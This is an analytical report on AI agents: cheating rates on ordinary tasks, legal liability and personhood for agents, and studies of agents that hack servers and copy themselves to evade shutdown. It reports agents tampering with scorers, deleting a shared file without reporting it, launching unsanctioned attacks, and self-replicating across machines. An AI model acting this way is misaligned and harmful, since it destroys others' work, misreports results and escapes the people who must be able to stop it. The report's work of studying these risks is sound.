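Newer models have behaved better than older ones in some tests and worse in others. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity when customers use the model, so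 the test measured what the model would try without them.

### How often do agents cheat?

Most users never ask an agent to hack anything, so tests of ordinary work are more relevant to them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The tracker averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models.

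GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Faisal lists rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

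Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so agents probably cheat more often in them than in everyday use. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Allowing the agent to delete only the user's own files would have prevented this. An approval step might not have, because the user may have known no more than the agent about who needed the file.

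### The sessions nobody reports

Defenders of direct access can reply that all these stories are a biased sample, because people are more likely to post about an agent that deletes a database than about one that updates a website without trouble. Most of the complaints are also minor. In the collection of 3,607 reports, 78.8% describe negligible harm or a loss the user could recover from, and only 121 (3.4%) describe severe harm.

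The number of incidents alone doesn't measure risk, because the number of sessions in which agents had similar access and did no harm is missing. The 121 severe cases could represent one session in a thousand or one in ten million.

Counting blocked actions isn't a reliable way to measure how often agents attempt something dangerous, because some blocks are false alarms. At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions. Auto mode mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if the agent attempted nothing dangerous.

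The count of incidents is incomplete too. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic discovered the intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse cases that companies have missed or kept to themselves. Harm to people outside a company is especially likely to go uncounted, since they may not know that an agent caused it.

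Anthropic's search is one of the few with a known denominator. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. In August, it found a seventh among transcripts that this review had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds then turned up no other case as serious. These figures look reassuring beside the 80% rate for Mythos 5 in the simulation, but they measure different things. The chance of harm in a session is roughly

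chance that a dangerous opportunity arises × chance that the agent takes it.

In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably never had such an opportunity. The simulation presented one every time.

Uneventful sessions are good evidence of how an agent will behave if its access and work stay the same, but much weaker evidence of what will happen with wider access, where dangerous opportunities arise more often. Yue's agent had run for weeks without incident before she connected it to her main inbox.

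## Accounts, money and legal responsibility without a human holder

The emails Summer Yue's agent deleted were her own, so nobody had to go to court over them. An agent has no legal identity, so a stranger who loses money because of one has to sue someone else. Courts generally treat an agent's act as the act of the person or company using it.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. When a program exceeds its instructions, judges can draw on the law of agency, which determines when an employee or representative binds an employer. They can apply it only by analogy, because a legal agent has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument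 of whoever uses it.

A company therefore can't easily blame its software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on the case of a man who had bought a full-price ticket after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the man about C$812.

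### One bad purchase from two accounts

Suppose the hiking guide needs 40 waterproof maps and the agent orders 400. The printer charges $2,000, half in advance and half on delivery. The maps carry the site's name, so nobody else will want the other 360. The outcome depends largely on whose money the agent was using.

| | The agent uses its owner's card and account | The agent uses its own crypto wallet |
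|---|---|---|
| Whom the printer can sue for the second $1,000 | The owner | Whoever started the agent, if the printer can find them |
| Who can freeze the money | The owner, the card issuer or a court | The company that issued the stablecoin, usually on a court's order |
| Who can reverse the deal | The printer, a court or sometimes the card issuer | The printer, by sending a new payment back |

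If the agent ordered through the owner's account, the printer would probably win. If an employee had placed the order, a court would ask whether the owner had given the printer good reason to think the employee was allowed to place it. A court could reason the same way about an agent that logged in with the owner's password and paid with the owner's card.

The owner's best hope is to show that the printer knew the order was a mistake, which is difficult when a program placed it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), an exchange had reversed trades in which a software fault led customers' accounts to buy cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court asked what the other side's programmer had known when he wrote the trading program, found no sign that he had meant to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. An order for 400 maps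 is much less suspicious than a trade at that price.

The card issuer can block further payments, but it may not return the deposit. US law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrive, and caps their losses from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. But the maps arrived as ordered, and the owner had given the agent the card. An owner whose agent had been hijacked by prompt injection would have a better argument, since a thief had in effect used the card, though the issuer might not agree.

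Now suppose an automaton runs the site. It pays the deposit in stablecoins from its own wallet, and then runs out of money. The printer could argue that the automaton is an instrument of the person who started it, but the printer has only a wallet address. If that person ever moved money between the wallet and an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court could order the exchange to name them. A careful person could avoid leaving such a trail.

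A court can sometimes freeze the money in a wallet with no known owner. In 2022, after thieves took nearly $8 million from the crypto exchange LCX, a New York court ordered Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, to freeze about $1.3 million that LCX had traced to one address. LCX's lawyers delivered the legal papers by sending the wallet a token with a link to them. But this works only for coins whose issuer obeys courts. Nobody can freeze ether, Ethereum's main currency, and freezing an empty wallet wouldn't help the printer.

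The automaton is also worse off than an ordinary customer if the printer cheats. A customer who paid by card for maps that never came would probably get the deposit back. The automaton has no card issuer and can't sue. The person who started it could try to sue, but would have to show that the money was theirs, which would make it easier for anyone the automaton had harmed to sue them.

### Permission from the user and permission from the service

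A service can refuse to deal with an agent even if the user has authorised everything the agent does. Amazon has been trying for more than a year to keep out the shopping agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. It told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that such agents weren't welcome, and sued in November 2025 after Comet's agent used the site anyway. The dispute was mainly about Comet not disclosing when an agent was browsing. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the agent.

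Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected.

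The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order on August 4. Judge Smith's opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) relied on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person", so the user accessed Amazon with the agent's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

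This reasoning may not protect every agent. Comet runs on the user's own computer, while OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse each have a computer in the cloud. If the cloud computer contacts the shop directly, the company that runs it has a weaker claim that only the user gained access. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, such as negligence law.

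Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

But the ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. Smith noted that the company can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since turned from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the amended complaint Amazon filed on September 21, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with data on its own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent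 Muse to shop there saw a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. A shop has a fair interest in knowing when it is dealing with software. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping rival agents out, because it sells its own AI agents. Perplexity says the lawsuit protects Amazon's revenue from advertising and upselling.

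Relying on contract makes the customer responsible, because the customer agreed to Amazon's conditions and breaks them by sending an agent. But an automaton with its own wallet may have no customer behind it. The closest it has to a user is the person who started it, perhaps months earlier and without mentioning Amazon. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide whether that person is the one who "accesses" the shop.

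### Would rights make AI systems safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving some future AI systems legal standing would make humans safer. They consider an advanced AI with goals that people don't share. People can switch it off or retrain it at any time, and it can't keep anything it earns. Each side then has reason to attack first, because waiting is dangerous if the other side is going to attack, and attacking still secures control of everything if it isn't. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

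Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue would offer a peaceful alternative to conflict with people. An AI could sell its work and keep the proceeds, people would benefit from the work, and both would lose this trade if they fought.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose trade is worth 2 units a year to each side, while a successful attack brings 10 units once and ends the trade. If *p* is the chance each year that trade continues into the next, the expected value of trading is

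2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 / (1 − *p*).

This exceeds 10 only if *p* is above 0.8. If an attack would bring 100 units, *p* has to be above 0.98.

So the argument works best for an AI that is strong enough to make conflict damaging but still needs what people can offer. As such systems become more capable, they may gain more from an attack and less from trade with people. The AI also has to believe that people will honour its rights. A legislature can later repeal the rights it grants, and an AI that expected this would have little reason not to attack.

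AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives another reason to consider legal standing. If an agent causes harm while acting independently, it may be hard to prove that any particular person was negligent, but an agent with property could pay compensation itself. Companies pay fines without being conscious, and an agent that needs money or computing power for its goals might also respond to the threat of losing them. A judge could also impose a severe penalty on a lawbreaking agent by barring it from using computers.

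In the map example, the printer could then sue the automaton directly, but would gain nothing unless the automaton had money. Legal standing would help creditors only if it came with a requirement to hold capital or insurance. The article concludes that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but that lawmakers should avoid ruling out legal personhood for later systems.

### A company with nobody in it

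An AI system might not need new legal rights if it could use those of a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing American company law may allow this. A person forms a limited liability company, a common type of small business, and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. After the person leaves the company, it can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program controls it without being a legal person.

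Some states dissolve such a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern proposes setting up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept either arrangement, and no court seems to have ruled on one.

Even if it worked, Bayern's company would have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks must identify a human with significant responsibility for running any company that becomes a customer. Unlike an agent that uses its owner's card, the company would have a legal identity but might lack account access. It could hold crypto instead. The printer would at least have a company to sue, with a name and a registered address, though, like the automaton, it might have no money.

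### The arguments against legal standing

The oldest objection is that an AI system has no body to imprison. Defenders reply that companies have none either. But AI Frontiers acknowledges that penalties work on companies because of the people inside them, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. Taking away an agent's money will deter it only if it has stable goals, understands the law and expects to be caught. Nobody has shown that current models meet these conditions. Someone could also restart a punished agent from a copy under a new name.

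A second problem is that the owner could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose a risky scheme has a 90% chance of earning $50,000 and a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. An owner who must pay for the harm expects to lose $55,000 and won't go ahead. If only the agent is liable, and it holds just $1,000 of the owner's money, the owner can expect to make $44,900 while the public bears nearly all the risk.

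Ohio representative Thaddeus Claggett, who has proposed a ban on AI personhood, wants courts to blame the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible, so a blanket ban doesn't make companies more accountable. That is mostly right about existing law. People can already hide behind underfunded companies too, though courts sometimes hold the owners liable. But that doesn't make it wise to create another kind of entity for people to hide behind.

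Losing an identifiable person who can stop the agent seems more serious, because it would matter even if the agent could pay for all the damage it caused. A judge can order an owner to switch off an agent, and the police can enforce the order if the owner refuses. An agent that owned its server and had a contract for its electricity would have legal grounds to object to being switched off. It could also accumulate wealth and influence, though AI Frontiers notes that a powerful enough AI might do so without any legal rights. Rights that carry more weight when more individuals hold them, such as voting, would be especially dangerous to give to agents, because one company could copy an agent a million times.

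These objections are stronger against giving legal standing to the agents of 2026 than against Salib and Goldstein's proposal for later ones. There is no conflict between current agents and humans to settle, and the people who deploy the agents already have a strong incentive to avoid paying for the agents' mistakes.

### The state bans

Four American states had passed laws against AI personhood by late 2026. Idaho passed the first in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The debate there was mainly about rights for animals and the environment, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

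Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills since 2022. Oklahoma's bill passed the state House 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21. Its sponsor, Representative Maynard, said in June that he would look for ways to revive some of his AI ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Ohio, Claggett's bill had not left its House committee by April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Regulatory Review also lists bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. A Wisconsin bill would have prohibited both AI personhood and marriage to an AI system.

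The enacted bans change little for now, since AI systems had no such rights before. AI Frontiers says their main effect is to stop judges from recognising these rights on their own. The Utah Legislature's broad ban, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, which it defines to include the rights of companies as well as those of individuals. But these laws don't settle whether an AI system can run a company that is itself a legal person, so they may not block Bayern's route.

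The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would address the worry about hidden owners much more directly than a declaration about personhood does. It would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager, and require owners to supervise their systems. Calling a system "aligned" wouldn't by itself reduce anyone's liability, and a victim could pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for harm.

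The bill would also attribute an AI system's assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". For the automaton's wallet, that could mean Conway Research, which wrote the software, or the person who started it. Each would probably want to own the wallet if the automaton got rich, but not if the printer sued.

Several of the bills, including Ohio's, also declare that AI systems are not conscious. A court can decide who pays the printer for the maps without deciding whether the agent is conscious, and a legislature could have written the liability rules without that declaration.

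### Identity without personhood

An agent can have a verifiable identity without having any rights. Ships and cars have this kind of identity. A number plate, for example, lets the police trace a car to its keeper without making the car responsible for anything. Several proposals would give agents a similar identity, but all of them are hard to apply to an agent whose owner can't be found.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An identifier could link to information about which model the agent uses, who is responsible for it and whether it has caused trouble before, which the printer could check before accepting an order. ERC-8004, the register that automatons use, is a basic version of this system. If an agent has no known owner, an identifier lets people recognise and avoid it next time, unless it has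 obtained a new identifier. An identifier gives them someone to sue only if its issuer verified the owner's identity.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, adds a way to prove what an agent's owner has allowed. The design extends the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. If the third token had covered only 40 maps, the printer's website could have rejected the order for 400 before printing began, which is better than deciding afterwards who pays for it.

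An agent without a human user couldn't obtain the third token, so it couldn't buy from any shop that required one. If an owner issued a token and then disappeared, the agent could keep using it until it expired, which is a good reason to make such tokens last days or weeks instead of years.

Shops and agents need common standards for this to work. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their agents, control what each may do and trace actions back to whoever authorised them. The guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns agents belonging to a known organisation. It wouldn't help find a missing owner, but shops can more reasonably turn away unidentified agents once honest ones have an easy way to identify themselves.

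Card networks can be stricter because they control the payment. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. In Visa's scheme, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop with a cryptographic key, so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers tied to a particular customer's permission. Every such payment is linked to a cardholder whose identity a bank has checked, and the bank can cut the agent off. These schemes rightly exclude an agent with no findable owner. But it can still pay in stablecoins through x402 wherever a seller accepts them, and there is then an identity check only if someone turns the coins into ordinary money at a regulated exchange.

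### Who pays if nobody turns up?

None of these schemes compensates the printer. Insurance could, and insurers would also have reason to require spending caps and logs before covering an agent. If an agent causes $50,000 of damage once in 10,000 jobs, insurance has to cost at least $5 a job. If the owner finds that too expensive, the agent may not be worth running.

Insurers need to know how often agents cause harm, though, and there is little data on how many sessions are harmless. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026, so a business can't assume its ordinary liability policy covers an agent's mistakes.

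Insurance can pay a victim even after an owner has vanished, but only if the owner bought a policy, and people who intend to vanish probably won't buy one. Drivers also have an incentive to go uninsured, which is why most countries make car insurance compulsory and many have a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. A government could similarly ban hosting companies from running uninsured independent agents.

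A deposit would suit an automaton better than insurance, since it can hold money but can't sign an insurance contract. The hosting company could hold, say, $1,000 of the automaton's stablecoins and use them to pay valid claims. That would cover the printer's unpaid bill but fall far short of the losses of the company whose live database an agent deletes. A deposit large enough to cover those losses would keep out nearly every small project.

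The hosting company is often the only party that a victim can find. It knows which server the agent runs on, receives the agent's payments and can switch it off. A legal duty to check who its customers are, or at least to stop an agent after a credible complaint, would give the printer someone to contact. This would also raise costs for honest customers and tempt some hosts to cut off agents at the first complaint, even one from a competitor. The duty wouldn't apply in practice to a host in a country that doesn't enforce it, or to an agent running on a computer at its owner's home. The printer could still refuse to print 400 maps for a customer it couldn't identify.

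## Agents that pay for and copy themselves

If an automaton sends the printer a bad order, the company that hosts it can at least switch it off. That helps much less if the automaton has already paid for copies of itself at ten other companies. People who fear a catastrophe from AI agents often imagine a case like this, in which an agent gets money, rents computing power to keep itself running, and makes copies until nobody can shut it down. The result would be a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system.

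### What the agent would need

In a 2024 analysis, METR called this threat "rogue replication" and treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of danger. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such an agent can last only if its income covers its running costs and it starts new copies faster than people shut them down. The Automaton is an attempt to meet both conditions.

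Human permission now blocks part of the way at every step, but each step also has a gap.

| Step | What people control now | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | Bank accounts, cards and the means of taking card payments | Crypto wallets, which need no account, and theft |
| Rent computing | Accounts at most hosting companies | Hosts that accept crypto from anyone, and machines an agent breaks into |
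| Keep running | The host's service and, for most agents, an AI company's model | Models that anyone can download |
| Make copies | A new account or payment for each copy | The same gaps, if the agent can use them repeatedly |
| Avoid shutdown | The power to stop any copy they find, since an agent has no right to object | Copies that nobody has found, or that run where nobody will act |

How much of itself an agent can copy depends on its model. An automaton that pays to use Claude can copy its program and prompt and give the copy some of its money, but it can't copy Claude, so Anthropic could cut off every copy if it could identify their requests. An agent that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can copy the model too.

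Qu and colleagues describe copies that keep all their earnings, copies that share a wallet with their developer, and copies that pay their developer a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that enrich the developer to appear first. A shared wallet is mildly reassuring because the developer can stop the copying by withdrawing the money.

### How many of the steps can agents manage?

Britain's AI Security Institute built a set of 20 tests called RepliBench to measure the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself, such as buying computing from a cloud provider or passing a bank's identity check. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

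The models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. This is a problem for those who think agents should need human permission, because accounts and identity checks are supposed to help most in controlling access to money and computing power. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

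As in other long jobs, failures compound. An agent that succeeded at each of the five steps 60% of the time would complete all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A second try at each step would raise that to 42%, but a bank that catches a forged document may not allow one.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested several of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy working. The researchers had deliberately given the server one weakness and left it otherwise undefended.

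| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs.

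Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in every run but moved the model across in only eight. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 moved it in 35 of 36. So the weakness AISI saw at the later steps in 2025 had largely disappeared, at least against an undefended server. All these models are now old, and their successors are probably better at this.

None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself, because a model that people rent from a company has no access to its own weights, the numbers that make it up. They copied an open-weight model instead. But Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the last was still working when the researchers stopped the test.

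The researchers had told the agent which server to attack. Outside a test, it would have to find one that was vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

### Copies on cheap devices

An agent that could run on household gadgets would have far more machines to choose from. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested parts of this idea for Anthropic. They split a small model across 15 cheap TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute.

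In another experiment, they told agents to spread through a simulated network of eight such devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

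Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target devices required no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists another limit, which Anthropic had acknowledged. The simulated devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread.

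Kurtzer is right that the study doesn't show an agent surviving by itself on stolen gadgets. It does show that small models still lack the ability to combine the steps more than they lack any single skill. New models have often overcome weaknesses like this, so "months away" isn't an unreasonable estimate, though it may be wrong.

### The money is still missing

Neither of these tests required an agent to earn money. The businesses that Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs gave to agents suggest that earning is the step with the weakest evidence. Qu and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, an agent that, according to its creator's LinkedIn post, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent had done the same work on that model, it would have had about $32 left for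 a server and all its other costs.

So an agent might break even in some narrow line of work well before it could run a proper business. It might not stay there, because a blogging platform may not accept 2,000 posts a week from one account, and a second agent with the same plan would compete for the same readers.

To replicate, an agent has to attempt it as well as be able to do it. Air and colleagues note that AISI's evaluations found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even as the models' ability rose. This is reassuring about an agent that someone has asked to book flights, but less so about an automaton. Conway Research designed the software so that successful automatons copy themselves, so their replication doesn't depend on spontaneous attempts.

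In their review of the field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies by how well they measured what they set out to measure. They rated the evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously "speculative", because the two studies on it pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence for loss of control in general "weakly plausible". These labels grade the evidence, not the probability of either outcome. The review covered only models available up to mid-2025, before the large jump in Palisade's results.

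Uuk and colleagues also point out that the evidence may never become very good. Nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent on the internet to see whether it survives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that using all the necessary abilities together, over long periods and in the real world, was "beyond current systems". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment, so the report now seems to have underestimated agents' ability to escape, though it still looks right that they can't earn enough to pay for themselves.

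### When does a population of agents grow?

A simple model shows why small barriers might matter. Suppose each agent funds *m* copies on average before its money runs out or somebody shuts it down. A starting population of *N* agents then becomes, after *t* generations,

*N* × *m*ᵗ.

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured *m* for real agents. A population of 100 agents shrinks to about 12 after 20 generations if *m* is 0.9, and grows to about 673 if *m* is 1.1.

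Qu and colleagues' condition that copying must outpace shutdown means that *m* must be above 1. Suppose an agent makes a copy every ten days on average. If it survives for nine days on average, *m* is 0.9, and if it survives for 11 days, *m* is 1.1. If hosts shut agents down two days sooner, a population that would have grown would die out instead.

But two days matter this much only near the threshold. If agents survived for three days on average, adding two would raise *m* from 0.3 to 0.5, and the population would still die out. If they survived for 30 days, removing two would barely slow the population's growth. Whether a particular barrier is worth having therefore depends partly on how close *m* is to 1.

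The agents could still do harm at a value below 1. At 0.9, the original 100 would produce about 900 copies before the last one stopped, and each could defraud somebody.

An *m* above 1 also doesn't guarantee growth from a small start. If copying and shutdown happen at random moments, the chance that a single agent's line eventually dies out is 1/*m*, which is 91% when *m* is 1.1. Someone who launched one automaton and watched it fail would therefore learn very little about whether *m* is above 1. If people launched 100 of them independently, the chance that every line died out would be less than 1 in 10,000.

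Several things increase *m*. Cheaper computing lets the same income pay for more copies, and better models make fewer mistakes while copying. Practice can also help. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45% to as much as 84%. People can also increase *m* by donating money to agents they find interesting, and an agent that steals computing doesn't have to pay for it.

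Competition lowers *m*. Copies of one agent tend to offer the same service to the same customers, so each new copy reduces the income of the others. A population might grow quickly at first and then level off when *m* falls to 1, as many animal populations do. Shutdowns by hosts, refusals by AI companies and failed copying attempts also lower *m*. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one attempt out of three, so it would have to make more than three attempts in its lifetime for the population to grow.

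The average *m* can look safe even when a few agents have an *m* high enough to keep spreading. Suppose 99 agents out of 100 have an *m* of 0.5 and one has an *m* of 1.5. The average is only 0.51, but after ten generations the one agent will have about 58 surviving descendants on average, and the other 99 will probably have none.

Conway Research presents this as an attraction, writing that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive". But selection favours whatever raises *m*, including habits that customers would hate. An automaton may leave more descendants if it spends less on doing good work and more on making copies. Since each automaton writes the prompt for its copies, it can pass on such a habit even if the constitution stays the same.

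### Would permissions hold a very capable agent?

Sceptics doubt that human control of accounts would prevent a catastrophe, and think that requiring permission mostly inconveniences honest users. They argue that an agent able to threaten humanity could surely get access to an account by persuading somebody to lend it one, hiring a person to open one, or taking over a machine that already has one. An agent too weak to do any of this will probably run out of money, and if it doesn't, its host can switch it off.

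The replication tests support the first part of that argument. The agents in Palisade's experiment broke into servers without opening an account, passing an identity check or paying. Better server security would have stopped them, but rules about who may hold a bank account would not. If dangerous agents are likely to spread by breaking in, securing machines will do more good than checking customers.

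The AI companies also seem less worried about replication than they once were. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. The companies may have good reasons, since even ten thousand copies of an agent that can't sell a simple product at a profit would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

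Still, the sceptics' argument covers only very strong and very weak agents, and in practice barriers are mostly useful against the agents in between. Models will probably pass through a stage at which they can run a scam and rent a server but can't reliably fool a careful bank. A barrier that holds during that stage gives people time to study misbehaving agents while it is still possible to stop them. That time could be short if models improve quickly.

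Hosts can switch agents off only if they notice them. Each copy in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If every copy had to wait a day for a new account and the number of copies doubled each day, one agent would become about 1,000 in ten days. If the number doubled every hour, that would take ten hours.

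Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments can't rule out self-sovereign agents, because it "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right, but reducing prevalence is still worthwhile. In the growth model, lowering the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.9 only reduces the number of agents at first, but eventually leaves none.

Identity checks also produce evidence of wrongdoing, because an agent without an owner has to lie or steal to pass one, whereas an honest agent can ask its owner to sign up. The lie or theft gives the host a clear reason to stop the agent. If every host accepted agents with no owner, a dangerous one would look like thousands of harmless ones, and investigators would lose a useful sign of trouble.

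The best argument against removing the barriers for everyone is that a host can't inspect an agent to find out whether it has bad goals. If the host drops a check for helpful agents, it also drops it for the most harmful agent anyone builds.

If a million owners each spent ten minutes registering an agent, the checks would take up about 167,000 hours of their time. That time would be well spent if the checks prevented one serious outbreak, but wasted if every dangerous agent broke into machines instead of renting them. I suspect some would break in and others would rent, because the owner of a stolen machine may notice and reclaim it, while a paying customer can stay for years.

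Controlling agents' access to money is an imperfect barrier, since crypto already gives them a way around the banks. Controlling their access to computing looks stronger, at least for the most capable models. According to Nolan, some are thought to have more than five trillion parameters, against 26 billion for the model on the TV boxes, and models that large have to run in data centres. An agent that could hide almost anywhere is therefore much less capable, for now, than one that needs a data centre, but this protection weakens as small models improve.

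### Handing over control one useful step at a time

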